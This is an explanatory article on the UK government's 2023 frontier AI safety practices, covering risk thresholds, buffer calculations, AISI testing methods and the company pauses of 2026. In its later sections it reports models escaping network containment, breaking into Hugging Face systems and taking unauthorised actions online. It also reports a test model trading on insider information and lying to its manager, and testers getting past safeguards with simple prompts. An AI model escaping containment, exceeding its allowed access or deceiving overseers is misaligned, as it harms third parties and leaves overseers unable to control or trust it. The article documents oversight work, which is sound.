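# The UK government's 2023 guidance "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety"

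## What the document is and why it was written

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists 42 safety practices for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The government published it on 27 October 2023, five days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and six leading AI companies released their own safety policies alongside it. The practices fall into nine groups, which the government called processes. They include deciding in advance how much risk to accept, testing models, keeping them secure, and checking the data used to train them. Companies could choose which practices, if any, to follow.

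"Frontier AI" means highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models. "Today's" has to refer to the time when the definition is applied. If it referred to October 2023, every model that has since caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 would count, even though the government wrote the list for "a very small number of AI organisations at the cutting edge". The definition gives no threshold for computing power or test scores, so somebody has to judge which models qualify.

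### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

The government wrote the list in preparation for the summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. One of the five objectives in the UK government's introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) was to discuss "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take", and the 42 practices were candidates for those measures. The summit focused on two risks: misuse, such as an attacker getting a model's help with a biological weapon, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left bias and misinformation mainly to other forums, although the list covers them too. Ministers told the UK Parliament, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI and the need to study them together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records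 that a smaller group of governments and companies also backed cooperation on testing new models.

On 26 October, the day before the list came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, as Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan explained in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The taskforce was a team of researchers and civil servants for which the government had announced £100 million, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes AISI's job as testing advanced systems, conducting safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The government gave it no regulatory powers and no say over releases, and did not want it to declare any system "safe". The same paper cites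 the list in support of testing by people outside the companies. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### From the White House pledges to the Technology Secretary's letter

Much of the list's outline came from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains eight voluntary pledges that leading AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. The companies promised to let testers inside and outside the firm attack their models, to share information about risks, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who steals them run the model), and to reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems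 such as climate change and cancer.

Pledges that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then released, which excluded GPT-4. The UK guidance covers more models because its definition also includes those that match the best available at the time.

In September 2023 Donelan asked the companies to set out their safety policies. Her letter is known mainly from their replies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* covers nine areas and notes that the company first sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) mentions only seven areas, but it covers all nine under eight headings and adds a ninth heading, "AI for Good", which has a counterpart in the White House pledges but not in the UK list. Google DeepMind and OpenAI (2023) also share some phrases,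 such as "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", that the government did not use for its final headings. Most likely, both companies copied the headings from the letter and the government reworded them before publication.

The UK government's pages list different numbers of companies. Its press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six that published on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seventh, Inflection, dated *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) 30 October. All seven now appear on the government's companion page to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). That page is dated 27 October and describes a single request to "several leading AI companies".

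Ministers later told Parliament that the seven companies had published their policies in response to the list. That account is incomplete, because Anthropic had sent its answers three weeks before the list appeared. The same request led to both the policies and the list. The companies did see the list before publication, so a draft may have affected the final wording of some policies, but a resemblance between the two is weak evidence that the list changed what any company did. Some of the replies refer instead to the White House commitments from July. OpenAI presented its reply as progress on those commitments, and Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) uses blue to mark promises that the company had added to them.

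### Nine processes and 42 practices

The table gives the number of practices in each process and the nearest White House pledge.

| Process | Practices | Nearest pledge of July 2023 |
|---|---:|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | 7 | None |
| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Internal and external red teaming |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Information sharing; public reports |
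| 4. Security controls including securing model weights | 8 | Protection of unreleased weights |
| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws |
| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Watermarks and other marks of origin |
| 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Research on societal risks |
| 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | None |
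| 9. Data input controls and audits | 4 | None |
| Total | 42 | |

The total number of practices is exact, but it is a poor measure of the work involved because the practices differ so much in size. The practice on outside evaluators contains eight instructions, on matters from time to technical access, while the last practice under research is a single sentence encouraging companies to share their findings.

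The government traced processes 2 to 7 to the pledges that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. These six processes cover seven of the eight pledges, because process 3 combines two. They address the same subjects, but some ask for more than the pledges and others for less. The American pledge on testing concerns major public releases, while the UK government wanted tests before, during and after training and again once a model is in use. Its request on watermarks was weaker. The companies had pledged to "develop and deploy" ways to identify AI-made audio and images, but the UK government suggested only that they research and "explore" such methods, and conceded that all known identifiers could be circumvented. It also doubted that the bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting a software flaw, would carry over easily to AI models, because it is often unclear how to fix a model's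 weakness or even what counts as one.

The government then added two processes of its own. Process 8 deals with people who use a released model to do harm. Its practices include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, identity checks on some customers, and preparations to withdraw a model quickly. Most of these depend on users reaching the model through the developer's own service. The government acknowledged that a company loses many of these controls if it releases the weights for anyone to download. Under Process 9, developers would check the training data for material such as instructions for making weapons and remove what seems dangerous, though a capable model may still work out information missing from the data.

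The guidance lists responsible capability scaling first. The government wrote that the order of the processes did not reflect importance, but it introduced this one alone and grouped the other eight beneath it as parts of risk management. Responsible capability scaling ties decisions about developing or releasing a model to limits set in advance. A company decides what level of risk would require action, commits to particular safety measures at that level, and prepares to pause if a model gets there before the measures are ready. The other processes support this one. For instance, test results help show whether a model has reached a limit, and security controls are among the measures a company might then require.

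AI companies began to publish such policies only in September 2023, weeks before the guidance appeared, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to do the same. The government's press release described several firms as already putting the approach into action, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which scored the companies' replies, found that only Anthropic had yet published a policy of this kind. OpenAI was still drafting its own and objected to the word "scaling", arguing that better algorithms can sharply improve a model's abilities without making it much larger.

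### A menu, not a policy

The government called the list a "potential menu" and told readers not to treat it as "government policy that must be enacted". It recommended no particular combination of practices and left companies to decide which ones suited their models. It did not expect the many AI firms working at lower levels of risk to do anything comparable. It also warned that some items "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable", that the list left out valuable measures, and that it would need regular updating.

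The government described the document's purpose in two somewhat conflicting ways. In one passage it was "merely detailing the current suite available", as a catalogue would, but in another it offered a guide to "what good policy might look like", which is closer to a standard. The wording of the practices is similarly ambiguous, because most begin with a command ("Give external evaluators sufficient time") and continue with "could" and "may". A company that ignores a practice breaks no rule, but anyone can compare its policy with the list and ask about the gaps. The government wanted outsiders to make such comparisons, and this was probably the most pressure a voluntary document could apply.

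Some frontier companies were already using a number of the practices, while other practices were still ideas under discussion in universities and civil society. The guidance seldom distinguishes between the two. Reporting is an exception, because the government noted that companies already published model cards, short public documents on a model's abilities and limits, but that other kinds of disclosure were still to come. The public authorities that would receive some of the information might not yet exist.

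The contributors came largely from research institutes and policy groups. The government thanked the following for comments, research discussions or suggested practices:

- in Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Computer Society, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long Term Resilience and four members of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI;
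- from the United States, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Future of Life Institute and the RAND Corporation.

Several of these bodies were already working on the problems that the list addresses. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release, and one of the center's researchers, Paul Christiano, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. A practice's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that it originated there.

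Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours halting progress towards smarter-than-human AI, thought the whole exercise too modest. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he judged most of the nine requests reasonable but considered independent risk assessment "glaringly missing". That complaint is too broad if applied to all 42 practices, which include outside testing and external checks on whether companies keep to their policies. But Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the danger each company poses and help decide whether it may continue, and nothing on the list comes near that. He also argued that what companies do matters more than what they write to governments, a point that applies to any set of published policies.

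### The vocabulary of testing

The government distinguished two ways of examining a model. A model evaluation measures a model's abilities or other traits, often with a score that others can reproduce. The usual example is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and look for ways to misuse or compromise the system. The two overlap in practice, because red teaming can also produce measurements. For example, red teamers looking for misuse of GPT-4 put the same questions about weapons to the model and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy.

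Such tests are mainly meant to find dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause significant harm through deliberate misuse or by accident. The government's examples include writing code that exploits software flaws, deceiving people effectively, and helping a user to obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons. It considered separately whether a model tends to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. A model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to, so testing for the ability gives little information about the inclination.

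An external evaluator is a person or body, independent of the developer, that tests the developer's model. It can be a company, a charity, a university group or a government institute such as AISI. For example, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Early versions failed to do so. OpenAI also hired outside cybersecurity experts to examine the model. Testers under contract to a developer can be more or less independent, and the government asked only that companies arrange these relationships to minimise conflicts of interest as far as practicable.

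## Setting risk thresholds before a model is tested

Under responsible capability scaling, a company decides before it tests a model which results would make it act and what it would do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the concept to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The government's term adds the word "capability" to Anthropic's. METR was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which contributed to the guidance. When the guidance was published in October 2023, nobody had much experience of how such policies worked in practice.

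### Seven steps, from assessing risk to naming who decides

A company starts by assessing a model's risks before development and again before release. The UK government wanted these assessments to cover every plausible and serious harm, including unlikely ones, and to take the model's benefits into account. The evidence would include test results, the record of earlier models, expert opinion and audits of the training data. Assessing risk before training is worthwhile because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model that the company never meant to release. It can also save work, which is why *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends managing risk before the final training run. The company may need a new assessment if it trains the model further or gives it new tools.

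The company then sets risk thresholds, which are levels of risk or capability that trigger predetermined safety measures. It starts with an outcome it wants to avoid, such as a surge in cyberattacks, and works out which model capabilities could cause it. The government wanted companies to consult outsiders about the thresholds and suggested publishing them, because people outside the company would suffer most of the harm.

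The government defined these thresholds by the risk that remains with existing safeguards. Most companies have since based their thresholds on what a model can do. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines its levels by the danger a model might pose without safeguards, as METR notes in its comparison of published policies. A company can bring a model back below a risk threshold by improving its safeguards. Better safeguards don't bring a model back below a capability threshold, and once a model crosses one, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

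For each threshold, the company names safety measures in advance and commits not to take certain steps without them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a later example, has two levels. A model with a "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. One with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

Once the measures are in place, the company assesses the risk that remains, because the measures may turn out to be too weak. The government suggested that a company might accept this residual risk only after making it "as low as reasonably practicable". That standard depends partly on cost, so a company and its critics could easily disagree about whether the company had met it.

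The measures also have to suit the stage the model has reached. The government listed five stages: further training, small-scale use (such as by the company's own staff), large-scale release, the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible steps such as publishing the weights. It advised companies to try small or reversible releases first, so they could notice harm while it was still limited. It also warned that some models may be dangerous even if a company only possesses them.

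Later publications support that warning. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests shortly before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves during training or while staff are using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves between stages. OpenAI treats the start of internal use as a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code.

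The government suggested that companies prepare to pause both training and access to released models in case the measures are not ready in time. It also suggested warning customers that they might lose access and planning how to limit the disruption. A company cannot recall the weights of an open model once it has published them, so its last chance to pause is before release.

The company would regularly tell governments and other AI companies which tests it runs, what expertise it draws on, how it monitors its safety measures and who is involved. It would also tell governments when a particular model meets a threshold, and again before release, once the company has applied its safety measures and assessed the remaining risk.

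Finally, the company makes named people accountable for the main decisions. The board might approve the whole policy, and different people would hold the various risk management roles so that they could check one another. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This separates advising from deciding, but the leaders who decide are also responsible for the commercial cost of a delay. The UK government wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a company had followed its policy.

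### What makes a threshold testable

The UK government wanted thresholds so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. A company with such a threshold can plan its response and act as soon as it has the result. It also has less room to argue afterwards that the result does not count. Outsiders still need access to the results to check the company's verdict.

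The government gave the example of a company that wants to avoid releasing a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud". This is a reasonable objective, but it isn't testable, because observers could disagree about what counts as significant. A testable version might be that the model completes at least 60% of a fixed set of hacking tasks, with named tools, a time limit and a set number of attempts. Two people reading the same logs should then agree on whether the model had reached the threshold.

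Many of the published thresholds that METR collected fall between these two. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. The date and the type of user make this threshold more specific, but "meaningful" is still a matter of judgement. Anthropic's threshold for such weapons specifies people with a basic technical background and relies on the word "significantly". Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. The AI companies xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores.

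A threshold based on test scores is easier to agree on, but it may still be in the wrong place. A model that scores 55% on the hacking tasks, below the threshold, may still be dangerous because the tasks left out the kind of attack it does best. The UK government admitted that, because the science of evaluation was so new, companies were unlikely to find tests that would detect every identified risk reliably enough. Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that no small team can match what the whole internet will get out of a model after release, and that companies should set their thresholds with this in mind.

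The guidance says companies could consider more than fixed tests, including surprising results from exploratory work, expert forecasts, warnings from other developers, and what the model might do in combination with other models or tools. This would catch more dangers, but it brings back the disagreement that testable thresholds were supposed to remove, since two experts can read the same forecast differently.

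The guidance does not specify what should happen when the tests and the wider evidence conflict. One solution would be to let alarming evidence trigger safety measures even when a model scores below the threshold, but not let reassuring evidence waive them when it scores above. This would cause some false alarms, because a test can overstate a danger as well as miss one.

Companies also need some freedom to correct a bad threshold, and the government expected them to refine theirs periodically. But a company could easily abuse that freedom by changing a threshold after seeing a model's score, which would make the threshold useless. It would be safer to make changes between models and explain them publicly.

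### Buffer thresholds: a worked example

Even a good threshold can fail if the company tests too rarely. A model may be well below the threshold at one test and far above it at the next, leaving the company with a dangerous model before the safeguards are ready. The UK government called this "overshooting" and suggested adding buffer thresholds, which are set lower to trigger action early.

In a hypothetical example, a company decides that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60% on its hacking test. It pauses training at regular checkpoints to test the model, which scores 12%, then 24%, then 38%. Each score may be wrong by up to 5 percentage points in either direction.

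The score rose by 12 points between the first two checkpoints and by 14 between the next two. To find its buffer threshold, the company subtracts the larger rise and the measurement error from the danger line:

60 − 14 − 5 = 41

A model that scores just under 41 might have a true score of just under 46. If it then improves by another 14 points, it will still be just under 60 at the next checkpoint. From 41 upwards, the company can no longer be sure that another round of training will be safe, even if progress is no faster than before. The latest score is 38, so the company continues training.

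The calculation fails if the next rise is larger than any before it. The table shows what the model could score at the next checkpoint, given that its real score now is between 33 and 43.

| Real rise before the next checkpoint | Possible real score | Has the model crossed 60? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 14 points | 47 to 57 | No |
| 18 points | 51 to 61 | Possibly |
| 28 points | 61 to 71 | Yes |

In the last case the model passes both the buffer and the danger line in a single interval, so the company gets no early warning. Two earlier rises are very little evidence that this will not happen. The model could also improve without further training, for instance if somebody gives it a better tool.

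The figure of 14 is also uncertain, because it is the difference between two uncertain scores. If the real scores were 19 and 43 instead of 24 and 38, the model improved by 24 points. Allowing for this would put the buffer at 60 − 24 − 5 = 31, which the model has already passed. But if the test is always wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel and the rise really is 14. The same three results can therefore justify either continuing or stopping, depending on how the company treats the measurement errors.

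A company can reduce the danger by testing more often, so that the model has less time to improve between tests. It can also lower the buffer further, though this causes more unnecessary delays. Neither measure protects it completely against a sudden jump in capability, so the safest course is to have the safeguards ready well before the scores seem to require them.

### What pausing has meant in practice

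By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies. METR found that nine of the policies set conditions for holding back a release and eight set conditions for halting development. In 2026 several companies paused some of their work, though mostly for reasons other than a test score.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as it later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*. An incident triggered the pause, and there is no sign that a threshold did. On 20 September a research model got around the network restrictions of its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed,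 and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

The dates also suggest that a threshold did not cause the pause. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The pause began almost three weeks later, on the day of the incident.

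The failed shutdown exposed a gap in the UK guidance. Its practice on pausing covers customers, contingency plans and open models, but it does not suggest checking that the company can actually stop a run. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause a suspicious activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, but after the incident it had to improve its system for stopping runs. By November a central system could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

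OpenAI's conditions for restarting were only partly testable. It promised to validate its fixes and do more adversarial testing, which outsiders could in principle check. But it also told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. That condition is harder to test because two observers with the same information might well differ in their confidence.

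An earlier pause came closer to what the UK government had described. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave two main reasons. In July, one of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold. It did not say how much each reason contributed to the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold alone would have led to a pause.

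The threshold itself did have some effects. After judging on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI began monitoring all use of the model with tools. It also required its strictest security for work on Astra, and much of that work remained paused until it met the new standard. OpenAI acted 25 days before it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, which gave it some of the benefit of a buffer. However, it worked out many of the security requirements only after the July break-in, whereas the practice in the UK guidance is to settle them in advance.

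Anthropic changed course within weeks. In August it cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (The Next Web). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported that by 1 September the company had paused some training because its model Claude had taken unauthorised actions. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the actions took place on the internet and involved agents in testing environments.

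OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

In most of these cases the companies reacted to a model's behaviour, but their thresholds mainly concerned its capabilities. The UK guidance covers such incidents only as part of the wider evidence, which is weighed by judgement. But behaviour can have testable thresholds too. For example, OpenAI's system is now supposed to stop a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Observers with the same logs should be able to agree on whether the model reached the internet, and the rule does not depend on predicting how capable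 the next model will be.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument about the risks, backed by evidence. Training would wait until the company had explained why it was safe to go on, whereas with thresholds alone it continues until a test gives a bad result. OpenAI conceded that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

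Any company that pauses alone also risks falling behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to set its thresholds high or interpret them generously. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not yet proposed where the first threshold should be.

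## Choosing what to test and when

A threshold is useful only if the company tests for the right thing, and early enough to act on the result. The UK government covered this in its second process, model evaluations and red teaming. It suggested testing for dangerous capabilities, lack of controllability, societal harms and system security, starting before a model is trained and continuing after its release. AISI then had to turn these suggestions into tests that it could finish before a company's release date.

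### Four targets

Hacking, deception and help with weapons are the main dangerous capabilities. The UK government also considered models that persuade people to take costly actions or help someone troubleshoot an attempt to make a biological weapon. A quiz on weapons facts could easily miss the ability to troubleshoot.

Controllability concerns a model's unwanted tendencies, which many researchers call misalignment. The government's only example was a model that copies itself to other computers and runs there. The example is awkward because self-copying is an ability. Telling the model to copy itself tests that ability, so a tester who wants to measure the tendency has to let the model choose whether to do it.

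Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, built a test of that kind. AISI showed it at the Bletchley summit and described it in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). A language model managed the share portfolio of a fictional company. It had information that insider trading was illegal, but one simulated colleague warned that the company might go bankrupt and another passed on a tip about a coming merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied when its manager asked about the trade. AISI acknowledged that one staged example cannot show how often models would do this in real use.

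The government's example of a societal harm was bias. A model might reinforce stereotypes or unfairly sway a decision against someone. The government acknowledged that people interpret "bias" in different ways.

System security concerns attacks on the model itself, such as tampering with its training data, reconstructing private data from its answers, or copying it by questioning it repeatedly. Security is the only target for which the government made testing a condition of release, although it did not say the model had to pass.

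### Tests and the decisions they inform

The government matched each stage of testing to a decision. In the table, "fine-tuning" means a shorter round of extra training that adapts a model to particular tasks or changes its behaviour.

| Stage | What the company tests | What the results inform |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier or similar models, to see how their abilities grow with size | The risk assessment for the new model |
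| During training and fine-tuning | The new model, at checkpoints that the company can fix in advance | Whether to pause or adjust the training |
| Before release | The finished model, extensively | Whether and how to release it, and how governments and customers respond |
| After release | The model in use, at regular intervals and after major changes | Whether to improve safeguards, tighten security, limit access or withdraw a version |

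The early tests produce a forecast, and the checkpoints show where it was wrong while the company can still change its plans. Such forecasts are difficult to make. When AISI put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period. A company with only the early scores would have had little basis for predicting the later ones.

The government proposed that the intensity of testing before release should depend on the model's abilities and novelty, its likely uses and the number of people it would affect. It did not specify how long testing should last. It also wanted businesses that build a model into their own products to test it in that setting, and developers to give them the information they need to do so. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications, for example, could find biases that a general test would miss.

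The schedule is less clear about use by a company's own staff. In its practices on capability scaling, the government counted such use as a small-scale form of deployment, which suggests that the extensive tests should come before it. But the testing practices do not mention staff use. A company that took "deployment" to mean public release could give its staff a model that had been through only the checkpoint tests.

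### AISI's first tests

AISI was three months old when it published its approach in February 2024. It lacked the capacity to test every model, so it chose those most likely to have harmful abilities, judging partly by the computing power used in training and how widely available each model would be.

AISI worked in four areas. Misuse, societal impacts, and autonomous systems (which act in the world with little supervision) followed the government's targets fairly closely. The fourth was safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. With the firm Faculty AI, AISI found that users could get past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and that more sophisticated techniques took only a couple of hours. AISI did not list data poisoning or model theft among its priorities, which left much of system security to the companies.

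AISI used four methods:

- Automated tests put sets of questions to a model. They cover a lot of ground without going deep, and show testers where to look next.
- In red teaming, experts in a field spend time with the model, testing its abilities and trying to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare what people can do with the model's help and what they can do with existing tools, such as a search engine.
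- Agent tests give the model tools, such as a web browser, and measure how far it gets with a long task on its own.

The human uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model, is the most important addition to the 2023 text. If a model gives a dangerous answer that anyone could have found online, it adds little risk. Benchmarks and red teaming may not show this, because they don't have to include people working without the model.

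One of AISI's early studies had this weakness. The security company Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks, and its experts compared a model's performance on each task with an expert's. They concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. But no novices attempted the tasks without a model, so the size of the benefit was a matter of expert opinion.

AISI's test of career advice was better controlled. Its researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The model played a friend who had got to know the user over time and recommended a career. For a teenager interested in French and history, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent.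 For becoming a historian, the figures were 4% and 74%.

This defines "bias" in a way that others can check, as a change in the model's advice based on a fact that should not matter. The researchers also chose a case in which bias could cost somebody money, because the recommended careers pay differently. It is less clear what a company should do with the result, because AISI did not suggest how large a difference would be unacceptable. The test also did not establish how often teenagers tell a chatbot what their parents do for a living. AISI said it wanted to base later tests on more realistic user behaviour.

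### Testing to a deadline

By October 2024, AISI had tested several models before release, and one of its main difficulties was doing rigorous work in the time available. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot system with three tiers.

Light testing is automated and covers many areas. It takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results suggest that a model has advanced beyond its predecessors in a worrying area, AISI moves to standard testing, which takes one to two weeks. Staff tailor prompts and tools to the model, devise new attacks and do some red teaming. If there is a large jump in ability, or standard testing produces an alarming result, AISI moves to elevated testing, which includes full expert red teaming and possibly a human uplift study. This can take several weeks.

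The government wanted the intensity of testing to match the risk, but a company may not know the risk until it has tested the model. The tiers address this by using less intensive tests to decide when more intensive ones are worthwhile. In practice, the government's request for "sufficient time" might mean a month or more, since a model that went through all three tiers could easily need that long.

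The drawback is that if light testing misses a danger, nobody runs the deeper tests that might have found it. AISI called it an open question how well results from one tier predict those of the next. Even so, the general approach has spread. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to identify which decision a test will inform and then start with light tests.

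AISI was also more specific about when to test again. The government had mentioned major updates, further training and new tools. AISI added developments elsewhere, such as a newly published way round safeguards, which can make another test necessary even if the developer hasn't changed the model. Small updates can matter too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which AISI received after it had reported on the model. The later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, including the harder one, which no model had completed before.

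#### Baselines and elicitation

A model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks might be worse than a student or better than most professionals. AISI therefore compares each model with people or with other leading models. The 2023 text includes no practice on such baselines. Human baselines are hard to produce because the scores depend on whether the participants are experts, how long they have, whether they can use the internet and whether they are paid to do well.

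Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do. AISI adjusts the prompts and settings, trains the model further, breaks its safeguards, and builds software around it that supplies tools or prompts it to try again. The government had suggested giving outside testers some of the necessary access, but it mentioned elicitation only as knowledge that could be dangerous to spread. It never advised testers to try hard to bring out a model's full abilities. This is a serious omission, because a test done with little effort makes a model look safe. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. It also describes current methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another.

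How hard testers should work depends on who they think might misuse the model. If they are worried about novices, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with real novices. They have to work much harder if the concern is a well-funded criminal group.

#### Separating practice tasks from test tasks

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, whatever the prompt. If a tester tries 20 prompts on all 50 tasks and reports the best score, that score will average about 53% through luck alone. On new tasks, the same prompt would average 40%.

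AISI prevents this by using one set of tasks to tune the prompts and another for the final test. Machine learning researchers had done this for years, but the 2023 text does not mention it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union that includes AISI, has since recommended it. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests setting aside two to five tasks for initial exploration, then using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and with a small set of tasks they make the final score rather noisy. Dividing the 50 tasks in the example this way would leave only 10 to 15 for the final test.

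#### Writing the plan in advance

The government had asked companies to set thresholds before testing. AISI goes further and writes the test plan in advance, including the tasks, scoring, elicitation rules and even a draft of the report. The plan leaves out the final prompts and settings because these depend on the model. AISI calls this preregistration, a scientific term for committing to a method before collecting data. Its main purpose is to save time, since reviewers can find faults in the plan before the model arrives. Preregistration should also make it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the scores.

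AISI also wants tests to show how close a model is to a threshold it has not yet reached. One solution is to give partial credit. For example, one of AISI's simulated network attacks has 32 steps, and AISI records how many each model completes. Buffer thresholds need this kind of gradual measure, because a company that only recorded whether the model finished would see repeated failures and then a sudden success.

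### How reliable the tests are now

In 2023 the government admitted that many properties of models had no accepted test, and that it was unclear how reliable or predictive existing tests were. It encouraged companies to develop better methods or help others to do so, for instance by providing computing infrastructure. It also wanted them to share what they learned, unless that would be harmful. AISI has since done a good deal of this work, and has found that tests can overestimate or underestimate what they measure.

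#### Tests that understate ability

Testers usually limit how much computing a model can use on each task, often by capping the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This seemed reasonable until late 2025, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens did not help.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true of new models. AISI and the security company Irregular had given models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold. At the higher limit, an attempt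 cost about $10 on average, which most attackers could easily afford, although a tester has to pay for many tasks and repeated attempts.

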